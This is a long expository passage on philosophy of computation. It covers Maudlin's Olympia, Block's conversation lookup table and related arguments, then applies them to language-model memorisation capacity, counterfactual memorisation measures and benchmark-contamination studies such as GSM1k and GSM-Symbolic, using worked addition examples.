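In a reply on his website, Chalmers argues that Bishop's deletions turn the robot into a "wind-up" system that can go through only one sequence of states, and that they would plausibly destroy its beliefs and other cognitive states in the process. Chalmers's argument about silicon chips depends on preserving those states, so he thinks Bishop cannot use it here.

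Bishop had anticipated an appeal to sensitivity. He supposes that a fault leaves the robot's image store permanently holding a picture of a red square. The robot then reports red whatever is in front of its camera, but its program receives the same data as before, so its experience of the red square should be unchanged. Chalmers replies that this robot, like a blind person, has lost its sensitivity to the outside world, but that its internal processes would still respond differently if their states were different.

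The same distinction applies to adding machines. A carrying machine whose keypad is stuck on 47 + 38 always prints 85, and so does a machine that has only the two rules for that sum. But if a mechanic opens both machines and sets the digits inside to 42 and 35, the one with the stuck keypad prints 77 and the other stops.

This answers Bishop's example of the faulty image store, but Olympia remains a problem. Olympia is sensitive to its tape until the metal is in place, so anyone who thinks consciousness requires sensitivity must accept that the metal could end a toothache without touching anything. Chalmers seems willing to accept such results. He argues that it is hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness, and not much harder to suppose that some of the relevant properties are dispositions. He therefore rejects the supervenience thesis, though in 1996 he noted that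 Maudlin's argument needed its own detailed treatment.

To support his view, Chalmers compares an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states. He thinks only the humanoid lacks consciousness. But this judgement may have another explanation. In a person, one brain state helps bring about the next, whereas in the humanoid a stored program may produce each state separately. If so, the humanoid differs from a person in its actual causes as well as in its unused possibilities. Maudlin could therefore agree about the humanoid and still deny that the metal matters.

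### A program and a single calculation

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses a program with the particular calculations it performs. She describes a version of his device that multiplies two numbers represented by water levels. If one of the numbers is always zero, the device only needs to empty troughs, so it appears to compute a constant function. Making it a real multiplier requires adding machinery that handles other numbers but never operates. By Maudlin's reasoning, no program for multiplication would be possible, which is absurd.

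She argues that whether a device is multiplying two particular numbers depends only on its current physical activity, while whether it is running a multiplication program also depends on what it would do with other numbers. She treats consciousness the same way. The bare arm has the experience that corresponds to its input and output, but it is not a conscious system, because it would not behave correctly in other conditions. She even accepts that leaves blown into a pattern that mimics her brain state would briefly have an experience.

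The multiplication example shows that the supervenience thesis is false of programs and abilities, but not that it is false of experiences, for which Maudlin had a separate argument. An experience happens at a particular time, and stimulating an area of the brain can produce one then. Hardcastle agrees with him that experience depends on current activity. But by saying that the bare arm has an experience, she in effect abandons the claim that only a nontrivial computation can produce one. She therefore escapes the contradiction without showing that all of Maudlin's claims are compatible.

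Hardcastle's account of a single calculation is also too permissive. If producing the right output for an input were enough, a card with "85" written on it would add 47 and 38. She recognises that one input and output fit many functions. The output 85 fits addition, but also a function that always gives 85 and one that adds 38 to the first number. If a device would print 85 whatever the digits were, its activity gives us no reason to say that it is adding.

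### Programs that work for only some inputs

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, accepts that consciousness depends on activity but changes the account of implementation. On his dispositional theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material. Computation requires no extra structure, so a system can implement a program that runs on some inputs but not others.

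This theory handles Bishop's robot well. After losing the branch for blue squares, the robot still implements the program as it runs on red ones, so no deletion would have to change its experience. The metal in Olympia's gears is also irrelevant to what happens on the expected tape. But the theory must still explain whether the arm is computing. The arm's own parts have no disposition to act differently when a trough is unexpectedly full, which is a reason to say it is not. If the idle copies of Klara are irrelevant too, the consistent conclusion seems to be that even the complete Olympia is not performing the toothache computation during the replay, although it could perform it on another tape. Maudlin's claim that Olympia runs the program on the expected tape would then be false.

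Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, similarly distinguishes a replay from a computer that goes wrong on unexpected input, which he calls a "derail-able" computer. The derail-able computer no longer implements the original automaton, but it implements a related one, which may be enough for consciousness. A system that replays the right activity without checking at each step whether it has derailed implements no interesting automaton.

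The carrying machine with two rules is derailable in this sense because it prints the 5 only if it reads a 7 and an 8, and otherwise stops. The arm in the adding Olympia prints the 5 regardless of the input. Checking also consists partly of actual activity. For example, when the latch opens at a full trough in Maudlin's Olympia, the water has to hold up the float.

However, a check must be able to affect what happens next. Suppose each float in Olympia is connected to a brake on the arm instead of to a copy of Klara. The device now stops on any unexpected trough, so it can derail. If someone cuts the connections to the brake, the device becomes a replay again, but nothing changes in what happens on the expected tape. Maudlin's question therefore also arises for this much smaller piece of idle machinery.

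Mallah answers this objection by denying that activity alone determines what a system computes. He imagines a grid of switches in which each responds to its neighbours, but the switches are piled in a heap, so only the wiring shows which ones are neighbours. A second set of switches acts at random and happens to match the first for a while. He thinks the random switches clearly do not perform the same computation. That is persuasive about computing, but the wires of the first set carry signals that the second set lacks, so the example, like Chalmers's humanoid, does not isolate the effect of a connection that stays idle.

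### Adding this time and being able to add

A device can carry out a computation on one run without having the capacity to compute the function over the whole domain. Four of the adding machines print 85 for 47 + 38, but they differ in what they would have done with another problem:

| Machine | Output for 42 + 35 | Problems right out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying machine, all 200 rules | 77 | 10,000 |
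| Carrying machine, two rules | None (it stops) | 1 |
| Adding Olympia | 77 | 10,000 |
| Adding Olympia, both carrying machines jammed | 85 | 86 |

The machine with two rules cannot add in general, but it worked out this sum by the column method. The jammed Olympia gives 85 whatever the digits are, and it gets more problems right only because 85 is the answer to 86 of them.

The complete Olympia can add any of the pairs, but it is debatable whether it added 47 and 38 on this run. By Chalmers's first definition it went through the right states, because it would have continued correctly from each of them with any digits. Maudlin would object that the machinery that makes this true did not help produce the answer. He holds that the physical activity itself should directly support the counterfactual relations in a program. Chalmers's later preference for automata with separately variable parts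 also counts against Olympia if the automaton has a separate part for the carry, because the arm, unlike an ordinary carrying machine, has no separate carry that an examiner could change.

Olympia therefore casts doubt on inferring what happened on one run from a machine's capacity. Bishop's deletions show that a run can stay the same while the capacity disappears, which is a good reason not to require the full set of rules for a single calculation. But neither argument shows that a single calculation needs no counterfactual dependence. The machine with two rules carried out the sum because its steps depended on the digits and the carry, even though it could have done nothing useful with any others.

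Neither argument affects the capacity itself. A missing rule or a jammed gear can remove it even if nobody ever enters a problem that would reveal the fault.

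## Lookup tables that answer every input correctly

A machine that would answer every problem in its domain correctly could still be using any of several procedures. The full table and the carrying machine show this for sums up to 99 + 99. Ned Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a table could, at least in principle, also be used to fake conversation, though someone who trusts behavioural tests might think conversation too varied for that and small sums a special case.

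### Block's conversation table

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first makes the behaviourist's definition of intelligence as strong as he can. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The system must be able to reply sensibly to everything the judge might have said, as well as to what the judge did say.

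Block then describes a machine that meets this definition. In an hour a person can type only finitely many strings of sentences. A very large team could in principle list all the strings that read as a conversation in which one party makes sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further remark, it does the same with the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far. A smaller version stores a tree, with one reply to each remark and a branch for everything the judge might say next.

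Such a machine would reply sensibly for an hour whatever the judge said, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliant moves are no evidence that the person copying them is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

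He doesn't require an intelligent being to process information as humans do. Martians with different minds from ours could be intelligent, as long as they did not work like his machine.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This reply doesn't work for the full table and the carrying machine, because they give the same answer to every input in the domain.

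### The zero machine and the prime tester

Chalmers came to a similar result while examining Putnam's claim about systems with inputs and outputs. In one of his examples, a machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. A second machine carries out a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, but it prints 0 at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. No choice of inputs can distinguish the two machines, although only the second does anything of interest.

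Chalmers shows that the zero machine implements the prime tester's automaton once it has a dial, like the one he used for automata without input, and an input memory, even though we would expect it not to. An input memory is a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a list of the inputs so far or a video camera.

The mapping assigns each possible list of inputs to the state the prime tester would be in after receiving them. Two different sequences of inputs always produce different lists, though they can end on the same tick of the clock. The dial covers any states of the prime tester that no sequence of inputs would reach. Each new input lengthens the list, and the longer list maps to the correct next state, so the system satisfies every strong conditional. It also gives the correct outputs, since both machines always print 0.

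A system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose outputs depend on inputs in the same way as the system's outputs do. Chalmers notes that a giant lookup table like Block's may therefore implement all of these automata. His only doubt is that a real table is finite, so its rules fail at the last entries, but he adds that a person with a finite lifetime may have the same limitation.

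The zero machine seems to qualify unfairly, because whoever sets up the mapping must do all the testing for primes. Chalmers considers requiring the states to be causally relevant to the system's function, which would disqualify a list that nothing consults. But the real prime tester's calculation doesn't affect its output either, so this requirement might disqualify the real prime tester too.

Addition shows that the result is not always a trick. A table could receive one column of digits at a time, record each column, and use the whole record to look up the next digit of the answer. After 7 and 8, it prints 5. After 4 and 3, it looks up "7 and 8, then 4 and 3" and prints 8. The record matters here, because changing its first entry to 2 and 5 would make the table print 7 instead of 8.

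Any device that adds correctly column by column must be in a different state after 7 and 8 than after 2 and 5, because the same next column must then produce different digits. Chalmers cites a theorem that any two automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common simpler one. For column-by-column addition, the simplest automaton is the two-state carrying machine. Every correct column-by-column adder, including the table, therefore implements the carrying machine in this sense. To say more about how a device adds, we have to describe its state in more detail than "carry 0" or "carry 1".

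### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers's remedy divides the state into parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the state is a row of values, such as [*S*<sup>1</sup>, *S*<sup>2</sup>, *S*<sup>3</sup>], and each value belongs to a separate region of the physical system. The rules specify how the next value of each part depends on the current values and the input. They must hold for every combination of values, including those that never arise in normal use.

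After the carrying machine adds the units, we could describe it as having three parts: the digit it has printed, the carry, and the pair of digits in the tens column. During 47 + 38, these parts hold 5, 1, and the pair 4 and 3. If an examiner changes only the carry to 0, as in the first example, the machine must print a 7 next. The rules even cover a printed 9 with a carry of 1, which no two digits can produce because they add up to at most 18.

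The full table cannot pass a test that changes the carry, because it has no region that holds one. The table that works column by column passes, because its record can serve as the carry. It would fail a test based on a more detailed description, in which the sum of the units digits, 15, had its own region and determined the carry. Which procedures we can tell apart therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe them.

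An input memory no longer helps much. Suppose each of three parts has its own record of the inputs, and an examiner combines the first part from one run with the second and third from another. The first part's next state should usually depend on the other two, but its record contains nothing about them. To get round this, every part would have to copy the contents of all three at each step. The system would triple in size each time, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size.

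Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system implementing a nontrivial combinatorial-state automaton does so because its parts interact in the right way. The exponentially growing systems remain logically possible, but he thinks they shouldn't count as implementations. He suggests excluding them by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, though he leaves the details open.

He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves the contents of a variable from place to place, so the variable has no fixed region. A trained network might be an even harder case, if it spreads a carry over many units that also do other work. But some form of independence is necessary. Without it, we could call any grouping of the whole system's states "the carry", and the combinatorial-state automaton would be no harder to implement than an ordinary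 one.

### Levesque's summation room

Checking for separate parts requires access to the inside of the system. Without that access, one can still sometimes rule out a table because it would be too large.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque (2009) makes this argument with addition. He is criticising Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives convincing replies in Chinese by following the rules in a book. Levesque objects that Searle's argument depends on what the book contains. He imagines a person who cannot add, in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back each list's sum.

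Book A is a table of the sums of twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each with ten billion sections for the second number, and so on through the twentieth. The person finds the right entry and copies out the number printed there. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding, but Book A would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10<sup>100</sup>. Storing only some of the answers doesn't help, because he takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries to be about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, and a table that size would have a one in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a random list.

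Book B is a pamphlet containing the 100 sums of single digits and instructions for working down each column, adding one digit at a time to a running total. The person writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add these lists, even if they don't know that the marks are numbers.

Two further books fall between these. Book D handles the columns two at a time, so instead of 100 sums it needs the sums of all pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, which are the contents of the full table. Book C handles ten columns at a time, using a device that stores the sums of all 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. Levesque counts both methods as addition with unusually large "digits". But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the person consulted the device once, he would call it looking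 up the answer.

The full table therefore replaces adding when the problem is 47 + 38, but looking up an entry is only an elementary step in adding a list of long numbers. The difference depends on whether a system combines its stored answers to solve problems it has not stored.

Levesque claims that once a complete table is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however odd, if it worked for all lists or needed only trivial changes to do so. Right answers in his room would therefore rule out Book A but would not show that anyone carried digits. He also assumes that the answers are right for all 10<sup>200</sup> lists, which we cannot establish by testing a sample, and we cannot tell from his argument whether a method that occasionally fails counts as addition.

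### Does an impossible table matter?

Block considered the objection that his machine is too large to build. He started from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings. The machine's tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but the judge's fifty sentences still give it 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

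He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists offered their definition as an account of what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. He added that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, because a space the size of a head could then hold any amount of tape.

Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks instead what the laws of physics allow. He estimates that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, taking 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. Each second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If a store needs at least one bit for each conversation, the longest test it can pass, in seconds, is

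*t* = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) / 16.7,

where *N* is the number of bits it holds. Shieber first supposes a store as large as the universe, with a bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across. It could pass a test of 36.6 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds, because *t* grows with the logarithm of *N*. The limit falls to about 27 seconds when Shieber takes into account that signals need time to reach the store and return. With a terabit in each cubic centimetre and a radius of one mile, it is 5.6 seconds.

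These results don't contradict Block. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, any machine with that capacity would count as intelligent, even one that nobody could build. Shieber's calculation bears on a different claim, that passing a long test is good evidence of intelligence in the actual world. For that claim, it is enough that nobody could build a machine that passes by looking up whole conversations.

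Arguing from size in this way still concedes part of Block's point, because it relies on how much the machine can store as well as on its behaviour. Block considers a similar objection, which would amend the definition so that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replies that this is a condition on internal processing, which is what psychologism requires.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, goes further and argues that even an impossible table would not clearly lack intelligence. He first insists that the table be complete. He estimates that the judge could make 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks at each turn, even with restrictions on what the judge may type. For fifty exchanges, he puts the tree at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes, though multiplying his figures gives more than 10<sup>18,000</sup>.

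Block had suggested that a smaller set of trees and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. McDermott replies with an example in which the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. If the programmer stores the name in a register and copies it into the reply, one branch is enough for all of them. But the program now keeps track of a variable, and McDermott thinks that anyone who adds enough such devices is doing research in artificial intelligence. The carry in column addition has the same effect, since it lets the same single-digit sums be used in every column.

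McDermott's main argument is that a program could generate the table from a model of a mind, so we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credit the model with. Block assumed that people would write the replies, which made it easy to say that the intelligence was theirs. McDermott instead imagines that scientists have a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour the model can pass through only finitely many states, and it almost certainly never repeats one because it remembers the conversation. Its possible histories therefore form a tree like Block's. A program could unfold the model into this tree automatically, as an optimisation, without anyone composing a reply.

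This is a reason not to dismiss the table's intelligence just because people wrote its replies, but it doesn't support claims about the procedure the table uses. If an engineer fills the full table by running the carrying machine on every problem, the table stores all the outputs but none of the intermediate steps.

The table could also reproduce the response times of a system that calculates. McDermott's version stores a time for every character it prints, so his Aunt Bertha takes longer over 40,803 ÷ 203 than over 347 + 702. Psychologists use response times to infer what procedure someone is following, and here the times would suggest a calculation that the table never performs.

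### How much a language model can hold

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Unless it can consult an outside source, everything it retains from training is stored in its parameters, which are mostly the strengths of its connections. If we know how much information the parameters can hold, we can work out which tables are too large for them to hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can store by training them on random strings, in which no symbol gives any clue to the next. With no rule to learn, a model can do better than chance only by storing the strings. The researchers knew exactly how many bits the strings contained. They calculated how many bits one would still need to write the strings down with the help of the trained model's predictions, and counted the difference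 as the amount stored. As they enlarged the data set, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

More precisely, the average was 3.5 bits when each parameter was a 16-bit number and 3.8 when it was a 32-bit number. The listed capacities are for models with fewer than seven million parameters, so applying the figure to a billion is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier, lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 for another family of small networks, again with random data.

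At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds about 3.6 billion bits. Suppose that it stores every sum of two numbers up to 9,999 as a separate fact. There are 100 million ordered pairs, and picking out one of the 19,999 possible answers takes about 14.3 bits, so the table needs 1.4 billion bits. The same calculation for other ranges gives:

| Largest number | Ordered pairs | Bits for the complete table | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
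|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10,000 | 76,000 | 21,000 |
| 999 | 1 million | 11 million | 3 million |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| 99,999 | 10 billion | 176 billion | 49 billion |
| 999,999 | 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 5.8 trillion |

The billion-parameter model could therefore hold the complete table for four-digit numbers, using about 40% of its capacity, but the table for five-digit numbers is nearly fifty times too large. If the capacity were only 0.8 bits per parameter, the four-digit table would not fit either. The five-digit table would not fit under any estimate, because each parameter has only 16 bits, which gives the model 16 billion bits in total. Storing 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 as one fact would halve the five-digit table to 88 billion bits, which is still far too many.

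The argument also applies to models that make mistakes. With 3.6 billion bits, the model could store about 2% of the five-digit sums, or 4% if it treats a + b and b + a as the same problem. If it gets half of a random sample right, it cannot be looking up whole sums in a partial table. Testing larger models requires longer numbers, because a model with a trillion parameters could easily hold the five-digit table, but not the six-digit one.

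All these figures assume that the model stores each sum separately. But sums have regularities, and a system can exploit them without following a correct general procedure. A hypothetical patchwork of lookup tables for adding numbers up to 99,999 could split each number into its first three digits and its last two. One table gives the last two digits of the answer. Another gives the sum of the leading parts, with a second version that is higher by 1 for when there is a carry. To decide whether to carry, the patchwork takes a shortcut and checks only whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more.

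The patchwork fails only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry. For 12,347 + 45,658, it gives 57,905 instead of 58,005. It fails on 4.5% of the ten billion problems, so it has about a 40% chance of getting twenty random ones all correct. Its tables need only about 22 million bits, or roughly six million parameters, because each entry for the leading digits is used in 10,000 problems.

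The counting argument can show that a model does not store every sum, but it cannot show that the model has learned to add. Researchers have found patchworks of partial methods in real language models, and these may fit easily within the available storage. A method that uses large tables can also get every sum right. With only 100 more entries, the patchwork could check the units digits whenever the tens digits added up to 9, and it would then get all ten billion sums right. By Levesque's standard it would then be adding, provided someone could easily extend it to longer numbers.

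## Testing whether success depends on having seen the problem

A model too small to memorise every sum may still have memorised the ones on a test. To find out directly whether it got 47 + 38 right because that sum was in its training data, researchers can retrain it without that sum and ask again. They have done this with small networks, but retraining a large language model costs too much, so testers usually give the existing model new problems that follow the same rule.

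### Training with the problem and without it

The counterfactual memorisation of an example *x* is the difference between two averages:

mem(*x*) = (expected accuracy on *x* over training sets that contain *x*) − (expected accuracy on *x* over training sets that do not).

The measure has to be an average because chance affects the outcome of training, for instance through a network's initial connection strengths. Vitaly Feldman proposed it for networks that sort inputs into classes, and he and Chiyuan Zhang worked out a practical way to estimate it in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

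Suppose an engineer trains eight small networks, each on a random half of the 10,000 sums, and then gives two problems to all eight:

| Network | Trained on 47 + 38? | Right on 47 + 38? | Trained on 20 + 30? | Right on 20 + 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
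| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | No | No | Yes |

The four networks that trained on 47 + 38 all get it right, but only one of the other four does. The estimate for 47 + 38 is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For 20 + 30 it is 0, because training on that sum made no difference. Eight networks are too few for a reliable figure, since one more right answer from the networks that didn't train on 47 + 38 would have lowered its estimate to 0.5. But the engineer can use the same eight networks to estimate the score of every other sum.

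This saving makes the method practical. Removing one example at a time would take about 1/σ² training runs per example to get an estimate with a standard deviation of σ. For 50,000 examples and a σ of 0.1, that is five million runs. With random subsets, the total number of runs needed for all the examples is proportional to 1/σ². Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the examples, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for each of two smaller image collections.

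About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. Some were mislabelled, and others were unusual pictures of their subject. Training without these high-scoring images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. Memorising training examples can therefore help a network with inputs it has never seen.

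Feldman and Zhang also measured how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which the network had largely memorised the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. A right answer on a new image can depend on a single similar image in the training data, so a definition of memorisation has to cover near copies.

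Near copies also make counterfactual memorisation harder to interpret. A network that only stores sums might still be able to use 38 + 47 to answer 47 + 38. If the engineer removes only 47 + 38 from the full set of 10,000, this network still gets it right, so its score is 0, the same as for a network that carries. If the engineer instead trains on random 70% subsets, the reversed sum is missing 30% of the time and the score is about 0.3. Each further near copy would lower the score again, even though the network only stores sums. The engineer could remove all the near copies together, but would first have to decide what counts as one.

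Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found this effect in language models. They trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. They scored each document by how much more often models predicted its next piece of text correctly if they had trained on it. A news item printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Two notices about stock options, which differed in little more than the company and the figures, scored about 0.04 each. The researchers wanted template text to score low, because they were looking for details that a model could only have learned from one document. Someone testing whether a model can add has more reason to be suspicious of a low score.

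A low score can also mean that the model never learned the example. Even models trained on the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, predicted them poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the sum of the two accuracies as well as the difference. When the difference is near zero, a high sum means the models succeed whether or not they trained on the document, and a low sum means they fail either way.

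Even a good estimate describes a training procedure, not a particular network. In the table, 47 + 38 has a score of 0.75, but network 6 got it right without having trained on it. Testers need another method for a model that nobody will retrain.

### A cheaper substitute

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a measure that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. They divide a training passage into a beginning, *p*, and a continuation, *s*. A model might continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it stored that passage, or just because John Doe is a common placeholder name. They count the passage as memorised if

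P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*.

Here P(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model gives the continuation after the beginning that originally preceded it. P(*s*) is the average probability of the same continuation after beginnings drawn at random from the training data, which the researchers estimated using 5,000 beginnings each time. The thresholds *m* and *n* are adjustable. The researchers set *n* by calculating the ratio for stock phrases that any model can easily predict, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

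To compare this measure with counterfactual memorisation, they chose 50 passages ending in a name, retrained a small model without each one in turn, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures. They then applied the new measure, which takes less compute, to two families of language models, Llama and OPT. In the largest of these models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that an earlier criterion had counted as memorised did not count as memorised under the new measure, because their continuations were common anyway. The same was true of about 40% of passages even in a set where each occurs only once in the training data.

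This removes many false alarms about stored text, but it cannot distinguish computed sums from stored ones. A network that carries gives 85 with near certainty after "47 + 38 =". Over all 10,000 sums, it gives 85 only 86 times, so the ratio is about 116. The full table gives the same answers and so has the same ratio. A high ratio shows that an answer is specific to its question, which is true of both computed and stored answers. The correlation of 0.71 came from names, where a model has no general procedure for working out which one comes next. Counterfactual memorisation, by contrast, would be near 0 for a training procedure that produces carrying networks and near 1 for one that produces plain tables.

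Tiwari and colleagues recommend using the ratio to rank passages but do not treat it as an exact replacement. They also warn that it may be biased for models trained further to follow instructions, which include most of the models people use.

### How many new problems are enough

A tester who knows the training data can choose problems that were not in it. Suppose a larger partial table stores 9,900 of the 10,000 sums and returns guesses for the other 100. A tester with the list of stored sums can expose it by trying a few of those 100. But developers seldom publish a complete list of a model's training data. Without the list, a tester has to draw problems at random, and each one has a 99% chance of being in the table.

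Ignoring lucky guesses, this table passes 100 random problems in a row with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. In general, a system that fails on a share ε of the domain passes *n* random problems with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, and about 3/ε problems are enough to bring this down to 5%:

| Share of the sums stored | Random problems needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
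| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If only one sum is missing, a tester must try 9,500 of the 10,000 problems, without repeats, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Real models also make mistakes on problems they can usually solve. A carrying machine that errs at random on one problem in a hundred has the same average score as the 99% table, so a larger random sample will not separate them. Repeating the failed problems will, because the table will fail all of them again, while the carrying machine will get almost all of them right.

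But a published benchmark is a fixed list of questions, not a fresh random sample. If the list is in the training data, making it longer does not help tell whether the model computes or memorises.

### Fresh twins of an old test

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated for a model if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. One way to address this is to write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible and compare the model's scores on the two.

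In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They paid people to write new problems of the same kind without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of them as a private test called GSM1k.

The comparison is fair only if the new test is no harder than the old one, so its difficulty was checked in several ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out a new problem from among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and averaged 4.4 new ones and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k appeared did about equally well on both tests.

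In tests between April and July 2024, the models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower. The scores of leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, fell little or not at all. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so it was not just repeating stored answers.

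The gap between the scores does not reliably show how much a model has stored. Suppose a model can solve 70% of such problems unaided and has also stored the answers to a share *q* of the old test, regardless of which problems it could solve. It scores 0.7 + 0.3*q* on the old test and 0.7 on the new one, so a gap of 8 points means it has stored about 27% of the answers. But if it can solve 97% unaided, the gap cannot exceed 3 points even if it has stored every answer. A small gap is therefore good evidence that a strong model can succeed without having seen the problems, but very little evidence about whether it has seen them.

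Hugh Zhang and colleagues suspect that some leading models saw GSM8k problems in training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its scores on GSM8k and on new problems, and it seems unlikely that the company took care to keep GSM8k out of the training data of its largest model alone. They think it more plausible that the larger model had seen GSM8k but had also learned enough elementary reasoning to solve new problems.

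They also calculated the probability each model gave the text of the old test, since models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed almost no gap. A version of Mistral trained for mathematics had one of the largest gaps but did not give the test's text an unusually high probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good steps in a solution, and the researchers suspect that these rewards passed on information about GSM8k's solutions.

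*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on such checks. It examines reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. In this study, the reward did not depend on the reference solution. Training on test problems could then change how a model behaved on them without a matching rise in the probability-based signs of exposure. A tester who checks only those signs could wrongly conclude that a contaminated benchmark is clean.

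Errors in the questions can also be mistaken for memorisation. The people commissioned for GSM1k wrote 2,108 problems. Others then solved them without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded the problems where the answers differed, which were nearly a third of the total. Had the faulty problems stayed in, good models would have scored lower on the new test, and the gap would have looked like memorisation of the old one. A wrong answer in the old test's key has a similar effect, because a model that calculates correctly loses the mark while a model that has stored the key gains it. Giving the same wrong answer as the key is strong evidence of exposure, because correct calculation wouldn't produce it. Liu and Lu's networks must have stored the wrong sums they reproduced for the same reason.

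### The same problem with other numbers

Writing new problems by hand is slow, and each set loses its value once it becomes public. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated problems automatically by turning 100 GSM8k questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filling in each template 50 times. Each template had conditions to keep the question sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test.

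For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions, which suggests that the models may have trained on some of the originals. Scores dropped clearly on the new versions for Gemma2-9B and the Phi-3 models, but negligibly for GPT-4o. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the spread of the scores as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But a spread of this size could arise by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18. The spread does show that these models solve some versions of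 a problem and fail on others, so they aren't following a correct rule without error, but people who know the rule also make such mistakes when they work carelessly.

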